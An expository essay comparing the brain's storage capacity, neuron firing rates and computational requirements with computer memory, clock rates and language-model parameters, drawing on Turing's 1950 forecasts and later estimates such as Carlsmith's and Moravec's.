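The largest spine head in the block was about 60 times the size of the smallest. Steps of about 17 per cent would fit 26 sizes into that range, and an observer measuring one spine could tell 69 per cent of the time which side of a step it was on. Since log2 26 is 4.7, Bartol and colleagues concluded that a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. Seventeen pairs is a small sample, and the researchers left out a group of three spines that shared a single fibre ending but were not all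 the same size.

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis with information theory. They found 24 non-overlapping size classes among the spines. If all 24 were equally common, a synapse would hold 4.59 bits (log2 24). Some sizes are more common than others, which makes a synapse's size easier to guess and lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

The figure varies across the brain. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* uses the same method and reports only five sizes, or 2 bits, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampal region. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* compares several mammals and gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine.

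The figure may be even lower in the visual cortex of mice. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* splits each synapse's size into a two-valued part, roughly small or large, and a graded part. Synapses connecting the same two neurons tended to match in the two-valued part but not in the graded part, which may be mostly random fluctuation. If so, the size of each of these synapses stores at most about one bit from experience.

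According to Merkle, estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^15. With 10^14 synapses of 4.7 bits each, the brain could hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits. The lowest synapse count at one bit per synapse would give 10^13 bits, and the highest count at 4.7 bits per synapse would give 4.7 × 10^15. The uncertainty about the number of synapses therefore matters more than the uncertainty about bits per synapse. The lowest total is a thousand times the bottom of Turing's range, where he thought the true value lay, and the highest is nearly five times the top.

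### Why people remember so much less

The middle estimate for synapses, 4.7 × 10^14 bits, is about 470,000 times Landauer's estimate for memory. Both could be right. At 2 bits per second, a person would need about seven million years to fill that much storage, so most synapses aren't storing facts that the person deliberately learned. Many must serve other functions, such as vision or muscle control, and their strengths are more like part of the programme than part of the data.

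Reading a synapse is also slow. A synapse often fails to pass on a spike, so a single signal reveals little about its strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated that matching the precision they had measured would require averaging over 145 to 1,306 spikes, depending on how often the synapse fails. At one spike per second, that takes about 2.5 to 22 minutes. A brain that has to answer within a second can't wait that long, but it can pool the signals of many synapses at once. Hundreds of synapses may then hold information that one could hold alone.

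*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes a related distinction between what an ideal observer could read from synapses and what a real network can safely store. The observer could inspect every synapse directly and read both its strength and its location. If a synapse could have grown on any of 1,000 neurons, its location alone adds about 10 bits, so the physical capacity may be even higher than the strengths suggest. A real network can safely store less than the observer could read, because it has to recover memories through spikes without confusing one memory with another.

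*Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) explains that when synapses have only a few possible strengths, storing new memories automatically overwrites old ones. Its calculations suggest that such synapses still store about as much as ones with unlimited, continuous strengths, provided the number of synapses per neuron is below a critical value, which is comparable to the number in real brains.

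A machine might not need the extra capacity. Merkle concluded in 1988 that people could build a device with human abilities using little more hardware than they already had, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". But Landauer had speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has much more hardware than its memories need. If he was right, a machine with only 10^9 bits might hold as much as a person remembers and still be much worse at using it.

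### Bits per parameter

Researchers can test this with language models, because they can control what a model learns. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge a model can store, using facts in a fixed form, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). They trained models on several artificial datasets, and because they had constructed the facts themselves, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to reproduce them.

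Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models could store up to about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was only an 8-bit number. A model with seven billion parameters could therefore store 14 billion bits, which they estimated to be more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Morris and colleagues (2025) put the capacity higher, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, as *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports. They separated memorisation from generalisation, because a model that has learned to add can answer a sum it never stored, so a correct answer doesn't always show memorisation. They found that models memorise examples until they are full and only then begin to rely on general patterns. The two results measure slightly different things, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats them together as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It then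 estimates the undisclosed sizes of some models from how many obscure facts they know.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need 500 million parameters to store Landauer's 10^9 bits. If each parameter takes up 8 bits, the model's physical capacity is 4 × 10^9 bits, or 500 megabytes. That is four times the knowledge it holds, while the brain's capacity seems to be hundreds of thousands of times the knowledge it holds. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models could use the stored facts flexibly in other tasks. This counts against Landauer's speculation, although retrieving artificial facts is much easier than the creative remembering he had in mind. The comparison also somewhat favors the models, since researchers have filled models to their limit but never a person's memory.

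A model would have to be far larger to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database that holds far more facts than any human contestant in the imitation game knows. Lu and colleagues (2024), also cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated that this would take about a trillion parameters, even with a hundred passes through the data.

### When 10^9 bits became cheap

IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, held five million characters, or about 3 × 10^7 bits. By the early 1970s, when IBM doubled the capacity of its 3330 model from 100 to 200 megabytes, a single drive could hold 10^9 bits, but it cost tens of thousands of dollars. By around 1990, a disk with this capacity fitted inside a personal computer and cost roughly $1,000.

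Working memory, which a processor can read far faster than a disk, took longer to become cheap. The Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had two gigabytes, 16 times Turing's figure of 125 megabytes, so a few laboratories had enough 15 years earlier than he forecast. In 1990, 125 megabytes would have cost an ordinary buyer around $10,000, and few personal computers had room for it. By 2000 it cost about $100, and shops were selling ordinary computers with 64 or 128 megabytes installed. Turing's forecast for the end of the century was therefore almost exactly right for home computers but too cautious for laboratories.

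How scarce storage was in 2000 depends on which estimate of a mind's storage needs is used. The costs below are based on round prices for that year, $10 per gigabyte of disk and $1 per megabyte of working memory.

| What the machine has to store | Bits | On disk in 2000 | In working memory in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10^7 | 2 cents | $2 |
| Turing's store for the game, or Landauer's lifetime of memories | 10^9 | $1 | $125 |
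| A network holding 10^9 bits of facts, at 8 bits per parameter | 4 × 10^9 | $5 | $500 |
| A network of seven billion parameters, at 8 bits each | 5.6 × 10^10 | $70 | $7,000 |
| The strengths of 10^14 synapses | 4.7 × 10^14 | $590,000 | $59 million |
| Von Neumann's total | 2.8 × 10^20 | $350 billion | $35 trillion |

By 2000, storage was no longer scarce for the imitation game, and wouldn't have been even if Turing's figure had been fifty times too low, but it was still scarce for brain simulation. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer at the end of that year, had enough disk space for the strengths of 10^14 synapses, but its six terabytes of working memory could hold only about a tenth of them. A simulation would also need to store how the neurons are connected, which takes more space than the strengths.

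The two network rows assume that somebody already had the parameters, which nobody did in 2000. The price of working memory matters more here than the price of disks, because a simple network uses every parameter for each word-fragment and disks were slow to read. A typical disk of the time delivered perhaps 20 megabytes a second, so a machine reading the 500-megabyte network from disk would need 25 seconds per fragment and would produce about twelve fragments in Turing's five minutes. Working memory could deliver the same parameters in about half a second.

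## Neuron firing rates and processor clock rates

Turing thought in 1950 that computers were probably already fast enough, because some of their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The gap is now much larger. A 3-gigahertz processor takes about nine million steps between two spikes of a human neuron firing at its maximum rate, and about nineteen billion between two spikes of one firing at the average rate. Yet in 2005, when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich used 27 such processors to run a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain, simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days.

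### How often neurons fire

Most neurons recorded in living brains fire 0.01 to 10 times per second, according to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a review for the funder Open Philanthropy. The true average is probably near the low end, because electrodes detect neurons only when they spike, which makes active neurons easier to find. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second for rodents.

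The brain's energy supply provides a check on firing rates that doesn't depend on electrodes. Each spike lets charged atoms leak across the neuron's membrane, and the cell uses ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, to pump them back. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, predicted that in rodents 47 per cent of the energy used for signalling goes to the spikes themselves and 34 per cent to their effects at the receiving synapses. The review *Synapses* notes that this budget is based on an assumed average of 4 spikes per second, so it can't be evidence for that rate.

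Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, ran the calculation backwards for humans, starting from the energy available and working out how many spikes it could pay for. The human cortex uses about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute. Half of that goes on pumping charged atoms, but most of the pumping only keeps resting cells at the right voltage, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules per minute for spikes. Each spike takes about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules' worth of pumping, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10^10 neurons:

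3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (60 seconds × 2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second.

The available energy therefore limits an average neuron to about one spike every six seconds. When Lennie chose every uncertain figure to lower the estimated energy per spike, the average rose to 0.94 spikes per second.

Later measurements suggest that spikes use less energy than Lennie assumed. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that a spike lets in only about 25 per cent more sodium than the theoretical minimum. Attwell and Laughlin, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, had assumed four times the minimum, and Lennie based his energy figures on theirs. Correcting this figure alone raises the estimated average firing rate from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second, well within Lennie's margin of error.

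Energy use strictly limits the average firing rate of neurons in the cortex. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. That rules out the average of 100 that Carlsmith found in several older estimates of the brain's computing power.

Single neurons can fire much faster for a short time. In monkeys doing a task, some reach 100 spikes per second. Lennie treated ten spikes in a fifth of a second as a strong signal and calculated that the energy supply would let one neuron in 312 send such a signal at any moment if all the others stayed silent. Attwell and Laughlin estimated a looser limit for rodents, with at most 15 per cent of neurons active at once.

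*Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2016) reports how fast the fastest-firing cells, a type that inhibits its neighbours, can fire. The researchers used slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of whom had epilepsy. They passed a current into each of 92 neurons for half a second at a time and increased it until the spikes became too small to count. The neurons' maximum rates averaged 338 spikes per second when counted over the half-second, or 453 when calculated from the shortest gap between two spikes. Neurons from patients without epilepsy gave similar results. These are limits under a strong artificial current, and a working neuron rarely gets near them.

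### Clock rates and heat

The number of clock ticks per spike depends on whether the neuron fires at its peak or average rate. The table uses 338 spikes per second for the peak and Lennie's 0.16 for the average.

| Machine | Clock rate | Ticks per spike, peak firing | Ticks per spike, average firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, as Turing described it in 1947 | 1 megahertz | 3,000 | 6.3 million |
| Ferranti Mark I (1951) | 100 kilohertz | 300 | 630,000 |
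| IBM Personal Computer (1981) | 4.77 megahertz | 14,000 | 30 million |
| Intel Pentium (1993) | 66 megahertz | 200,000 | 410 million |
| Intel Pentium 4 (2004) | 3.8 gigahertz | 11 million | 24 billion |
| Intel Core i9-14900KS (2024), at its fastest | 6.2 gigahertz | 18 million | 39 billion |

Turing did not say how he arrived at a factor of a thousand. He may have compared the length of a spike, about a thousandth of a second, with the interval between the ACE's pulses, a millionth of a second.

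Clock rates rose 38,000-fold between the Ferranti Mark I and the fastest Pentium 4, which took 53 years. In the next 20 years they rose by a factor of 1.6. Engineers could still make smaller transistors, the switches that processors consist of, but they could no longer keep faster ones cool. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second.

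For decades, engineers shrank transistors and lowered their voltage together. Suppose a new transistor is 0.7 times as long and as wide as the old one. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value, and engineers lower the voltage to 0.7 of the old value and raise the clock rate by a factor of 1/0.7. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1/0.7 = 0.49 of the old value. The transistor also covers 0.49 of the old area, so a chip of the same size runs faster without getting hotter.

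The voltage stopped falling in the early 2000s because transistors that work at a lower voltage leak more current when they are off, and leakage was already wasting a lot of power. With V fixed, the same shrinking leaves the power per transistor unchanged, at 0.7 × 1 × 1/0.7 = 1, while the area still halves. The heat from each square millimetre therefore doubles. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004.

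Manufacturers then put several processors on one chip. Lowering both the voltage and the clock rate by 20 per cent cuts a processor's power to 0.8³, or about half, of its original level. Two such processors use about as much power as the original and do 1.6 times as much work, if the work can be split between them. Since about 2005, most of the growth in computing power has come from parallelism, which clock rates don't measure.

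### One adder and 10^14 synapses

A brain has far more parallelism than any early computer. In the 1947 lecture that Copeland reprints, Turing gave enough detail about the ACE to work out how much this matters. Its adder dealt with one binary digit per microsecond, so adding two 32-digit numbers took 32 microseconds, and it could do about 31,000 additions per second. Suppose that a brain has 10^14 synapses, that one spike per second reaches each of them, and that each arrival takes a single addition, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total. A single adder taking the synapses in turn would need

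10^14 × 32 microseconds = 3.2 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 101 years

for one second of brain activity. With Lennie's firing rate of 0.16 it would still need 16 years. The adder works far faster than any neuron, but it would take 3.2 billion such adders to keep up.

With Turing's thousandfold speed advantage, one electronic part can do the work of a thousand neurons. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a machine would still need about 86 million such parts working at once. Izhikevich's 27 processors ran at 3 gigahertz, but his simulation was still four million times slower than the brain because each processor had to simulate billions of neurons.

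The century is also optimistic, because it assumes that the numbers are always ready for the adder. Turing expected the ACE to spend "a great deal of time" getting numbers in and out of storage and selecting the next operation. On average, a number would take half a millisecond to come out of its mercury tube. Turing expected good programming to cut this to about 150 microseconds, still nearly five times as long as the addition itself. With one such wait per addition, the total rises from a century to about 580 years.

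The improvement came from how the machine was programmed, with instructions placed at irregular positions in the tubes so that each one emerged just when it was needed. Copeland reports that this technique let the Pilot Model ACE, the small version that the laboratory eventually built, multiply two floating-point numbers in 3 milliseconds. Cambridge University's EDSAC, which also used delay lines but did not place instructions this way, took 4.5 milliseconds for a simpler multiplication.

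### Reading the store

A serial machine with the 10^9 digits of storage that Turing estimated would face a second difficulty. At one digit per microsecond, reading the whole store once would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The game lasts five minutes, so the machine could read less than a third of its store before the interrogator had to decide.

A mercury store of 10^9 digits would need about a million tubes, and each digit would reach the end of its tube once per millisecond. A million simple circuits, one at the end of each tube, could therefore check the entire store in a millisecond. The delay comes from sending all the digits through one central adder one at a time, not from the mercury.

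Turing could have replied that a programme doesn't have to copy the brain or consult everything it has stored. In 1947 he had compared a memory on tape to a papyrus scroll, and said that a book was much better because a reader can open it at any page. Similarly, a machine can find one entry in a sorted index of a million by checking only about 20, because each check halves the part that remains. The brain seems to be selective too, if only one neuron in a few hundred can be strongly active at a time.

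This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on having a suitable programme. The network of 500 million parameters that could hold 10^9 bits of facts uses every parameter for every word-fragment, and Turing expected a multiplication on the ACE to take slightly more than two milliseconds. Even with a large enough store, the ACE would need nearly twelve days per fragment. It would have to run about two million times faster to write two fragments per second. Turing's claim that the machines needed no extra speed is therefore false for this kind of programme. It could be true for another kind, but he did not have one.

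Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a machine can move between its memory and processor per second, has grown much more than clock rates. By 2000 an ordinary computer could read 10^9 digits in about an eighth of a second, so this obstacle had disappeared by Turing's date. Nvidia's B200, an accelerator (a chip specialised for running neural networks) in wide use in 2025, moves about 8 terabytes per second and could read the same number of digits in 16 microseconds. That is 64 million times as fast as the ACE's one digit per microsecond. The B200's clock is only about 2,000 times as fast, and the rest of the improvement comes from moving some 32,000 digits at a time.

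Large simulations can still run short of memory. Carlsmith's estimates in FLOP/s assume that a machine has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, and he warns that real machines often don't. Izhikevich could not store the strengths of all his simulated synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program recomputed the model's anatomy at every time step, which required extra computing.

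### A hundred steps in half a second

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) that neurons are so slow that the brain must work very differently from the AI programs of the time. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, yet people can recognise a face or understand a spoken word in about half a second. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, only 100 steps that depend on one another fit into half a second. AI programs often needed millions of steps for tasks like these, so the brain must have huge numbers of neurons working side by side at each step.

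A later experiment points to an even lower limit on the number of steps for vision. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and two colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether they contained an animal. Electrical activity on the scalp differed between photographs with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds, enough time for perhaps 30 steps of 5 milliseconds each.

The argument limits only how many steps can happen in sequence. It doesn't limit total computation, because a brain could perform 10^14 operations at each of its hundred steps. The hundred-step limit also applies only to quick acts. Someone who spends an hour on a proof has time for 720,000 steps and can write down the results of earlier ones.

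A single neuron's step may also be quite complicated. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of a detailed computer model of a rat cortical neuron to the nearest millisecond. A good match required five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the model's synapses, one hidden layer was enough. These receptors' effects last a relatively long time and depend on the local voltage, so nearby inputs can strengthen one another.

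If every neuron in the chain needs eight layers, a hundred steps become 800 layers. That is still short for a computer, which can take billions of serial steps in half a second, but the work at each step increases enormously. The eight-layer result is weaker evidence about what intelligence needs, because Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a model of a neuron in full, and the brain may not use all of that detail. A different kind of program might also imitate the same neuron with less computation than a layered network.

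Current language models have chains of a similar length. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters uses 80 layers to produce each word-fragment, with a few dependent operations in each layer. This amounts to several hundred serial steps per fragment, each involving a great deal of parallel arithmetic. The hundred-step argument implies that brain-like programs also need parallelism. Modern chips provide plenty of it, so they are much better suited to such programs than the machines of 1950, which had one adder each.

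### How much faster a machine could think

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used serial speed in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that machines could think far faster than people. He compared a neuron's peak firing rate of about 200 spikes per second with a 2-gigahertz processor, a ratio of ten million. A simulated person running 10,000 times faster than normal could read a book in a few seconds. At a million times normal speed, that person could do a thousand years of thinking in a working day.

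He also compared the speed of signals. The fastest nerve fibres, which are insulated with a fatty layer called myelin, carry spikes at about 120 metres per second, and thin fibres without myelin carry them at about one metre per second. Even the sound waves in Turing's mercury tubes were faster, at 1,500 metres per second, and signals in an optical fibre travel at about 200 million metres per second. A spike in a thin fibre takes 150 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain, while light in an optical fibre crosses a 30-metre computer hall in 150 billionths of a second. A machine can therefore be much larger than a brain and still coordinate its parts much faster.

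These ratios set a ceiling on the speed-up. To get near it, a machine needs enough hardware to do all of a brain's parallel work at once, and it must finish each round in a few clock ticks. Existing machines are a long way from this. An ordinary processor waits about 100 billionths of a second for a number from its main memory, which is 300 ticks at 3 gigahertz. (The ACE would have waited about 150.) If fetching data and passing messages between chips took a microsecond per step, a machine would run 5,000 times faster than a brain with 5-millisecond steps, which would still be a huge advantage. Comparing firing rates with clock rates suggests how fast a sufficiently large machine could think, given the right program, but not how large the machine has to be.

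Language models show how much of the potential speed developers have achieved so far. A model must finish each fragment before it starts on the next, and for each one the machine has to read the parameters from memory. For a single conversation this gives a simple limit:

fragments per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per fragment.

A network of 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. A B200 moves 8,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole network, and write one fragment, at most about 114 times per second. Its arithmetic units are fast enough for about 32,000 fragments per second, so more than 99 per cent of their capacity goes unused. Companies use more of that capacity by serving many users at once, applying each parameter to all of their conversations before fetching the next. This raises the total output but doesn't speed up any single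 conversation.

Developers can also reduce how much data the processor must read from memory. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for any one fragment. In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured it at about 1,040 fragments per second for one user on eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. Nvidia had added a small model that predicted several fragments ahead, which the large model could then check in one pass through its parameters. The same firm measured about 2,500 fragments per second on hardware from Cerebras, which keeps the parameters in memory on the processor itself. Both results depended heavily on cutting the time the processors spent waiting for memory.

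A thousand fragments is about 750 English words, and people speak two or three words per second, so the model on Nvidia's hardware wrote about 300 times as fast as a person talks. This is far less than ten million times as fast, and each fragment took nearly two million clock ticks.

The imitation game doesn't need even that much speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, puts human behaviour at 10 bits per second, so a person can convey only about 3,000 bits in five minutes. Computers could print that much in 1950. Each reply may still take a lot of computing, since billions of neurons may have worked on it. A machine that writes faster than it needs to can use the extra time to work on its answer. At 1,000 fragments per second, it could write 5,000 fragments of notes to itself during a five-second pause.

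## How many operations per second a brain performs

Published estimates of how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain run from about 10^12 to more than 10^21. The fastest supercomputers reached 10^12 FLOP/s by 1997, 10^15 in 2008 and 10^18 in 2022, so a thousandfold change in the estimate moves the date when hardware becomes sufficient by more than a decade.

### Scaling up from the retina

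In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain, and Moravec assumed that each one signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection:

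10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

This is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Grace (2015) converted this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using the typical ratio between instructions per second and FLOP/s in real computers.

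The size ratio looks too high. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but an adult's retina covers about 11 square centimetres. At Moravec's thickness, the brain would be only about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the total would fall to 2.7 million MIPS. But the retina also does more than Moravec assumed. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of his review, Carlsmith notes that the retina can also anticipate motion, adapt to different lighting and signal that something expected is missing.

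Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played about as well as he did, and its special chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would. That speed is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, and the fraction inferred this way depends heavily on the chess program. Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's level on a 1994 personal computer, which did perhaps 100 MIPS, so by the same reasoning Kasparov would have been applying a millionth of his brainpower.

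Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS was for very efficient programs that would imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He thought it was probably too low to simulate individual cells, because spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows each one only 1,000 instructions per second.

### Counting signals at synapses

Most other estimates multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second and got 2 × 10^16. In 2005 he estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to match what the brain does, and that a simulation detailed enough to reproduce someone's personality would need 10^19. Some neurons can briefly fire more than 200 times per second, but the brain's energy supply is too small for neurons to average that rate. With Lennie's average of 0.16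 spikes per second, the same calculation gives 1.6 × 10^13.

In 1989, Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's speed from its energy use instead of its firing rate. Sending a spike one millimetre along a nerve fibre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. If the brain has about 10 watts available for this, all its spikes together can travel 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second. With about one synapse per millimetre, that gives about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second. The result depends on the energy per millimetre and the spacing of synapses, both of which Merkle could estimate only roughly.

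### Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a human brain can do. He did not try to find the minimum. He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in the area. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

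He gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the work the brain's cells do. The method assumes that a process inside a cell matters only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Carlsmith assumed that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one addition, or one FLOP. His high figure was 100 FLOP per arrival, which covers engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for following how a spike's effect builds up and fades, and leaves some room for other complications. His range for synapses is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

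The program must also compute when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to update every neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second, whether or not a spike has arrived. The number of operations this takes depends on the neuron model.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
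| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 | 1,000 | 10^15 |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows electric currents through the cell's membrane | 120 | 10,000 | 10^17 |
| The layered network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a cortical neuron | 10^7 | 1,000 | 10^21 |

Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was probably more detailed than necessary and used it for his high estimate. He gave the network in the last row only a little weight, because it was a single result, still unpublished at the time, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network could probably do the same job.

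Learning was one of the largest uncertainties, because nobody knows how the brain does it. Simple rules for strengthening and weakening synapses take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. The usual method of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Carlsmith concluded that learning would probably fit within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. The brain also has slower or rarer signals, which he thought would add little. A neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a type of molecule that drifts to many cells. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

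He thought that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would plausibly cover ordinary signalling and learning. This range depends heavily on his decision to count work at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once per millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even one FLOP per update would put it at or above the top of his range.

### Where the experts disagreed

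The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that very simple neuron models, which add up inputs until they reach a threshold, were probably adequate. Markus Meister gave a reason to lower the estimate further. Neurons are noisy, so the brain seems to use many of them to represent one quantity, and a computer without that noise could use fewer.

Others thought the requirement might be much higher. Eric Jonas said that processing in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, could conceivably multiply the computation by 10 to 100,000. Konrad Kording suggested that learning might adjust the channels in a neuron's membrane, which far outnumber its synapses. Erik De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, so researchers should not expect the brain to be as simple as an engineered machine.

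Stephen Larson also doubted that very simple models would be enough, based on his work on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Larson said that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. That is a reason to doubt confident estimates for the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons. However, Carlsmith found that a shortage of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle to simulating the worm. Researchers still don't know enough about how its cells behave.

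Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, warned that the people who agreed to talk to him probably leaned towards lower figures. Several of them said that opinions on the subject, including their own, came partly from gut feeling or from the tradition they had trained in.

He also tried the mechanistic method on a computer chip, where the right answer is known. Nvidia's 2017 V100 accelerator has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock rate of about 10^9 hertz. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overestimate the computation needed to match the brain in the same way, although a model that left out something important would underestimate it.

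### Three other methods

The functional method generalizes Moravec's. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computation to the whole brain, assuming that the computer does all of that part's job and that the rest of the brain is similar. The brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by this factor gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

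The retina is a poor sample of the brain, because it is more specialised and changes less with experience. Carlsmith therefore also looked at the visual cortex, which has roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. The network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures per second. If the visual cortex only classified pictures, the whole brain would need only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and networks like this one still made mistakes that people don't make. Carlsmith took the evidence from vision as a weak sign that his main range was not far too low.

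The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This number is also a ceiling on the FLOP per second required to match the brain, if we assume that a computer needs no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith did not think the argument was conclusive, but he and several experts doubted that the true requirement was higher.

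The brain probably works far below this ceiling. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy needed for the information they handle. If the same ratio applied to the brain's whole energy budget, the ceiling would fall to between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^16, which is close to the mechanistic range.

AI Impacts used the communication method, which compares how quickly brains and computers move information. For computers, engineers measure this as the number of links in a large network that a machine can follow per second. AI Impacts counted each spike crossing a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain follows 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 per second. The few computers it looked at followed about 1.7 billion links per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, they perform the equivalent of 10^16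 to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio, since a brain may devote much more of its resources to communication than a computer does.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He gave a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are his personal judgements, and the methods behind them are not fully independent, since several use the same counts of neurons and synapses.

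### Matching a brain and simulating one

Simulating a brain's biology can take far more computing than matching its performance. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed at different levels of detail. A model that treats neurons in groups would need about 10^15 FLOP/s. Simulating each neuron and its spikes would take 10^18, simulating the electrical behaviour of its parts 10^22, and adding its chemistry 10^25. Simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43.

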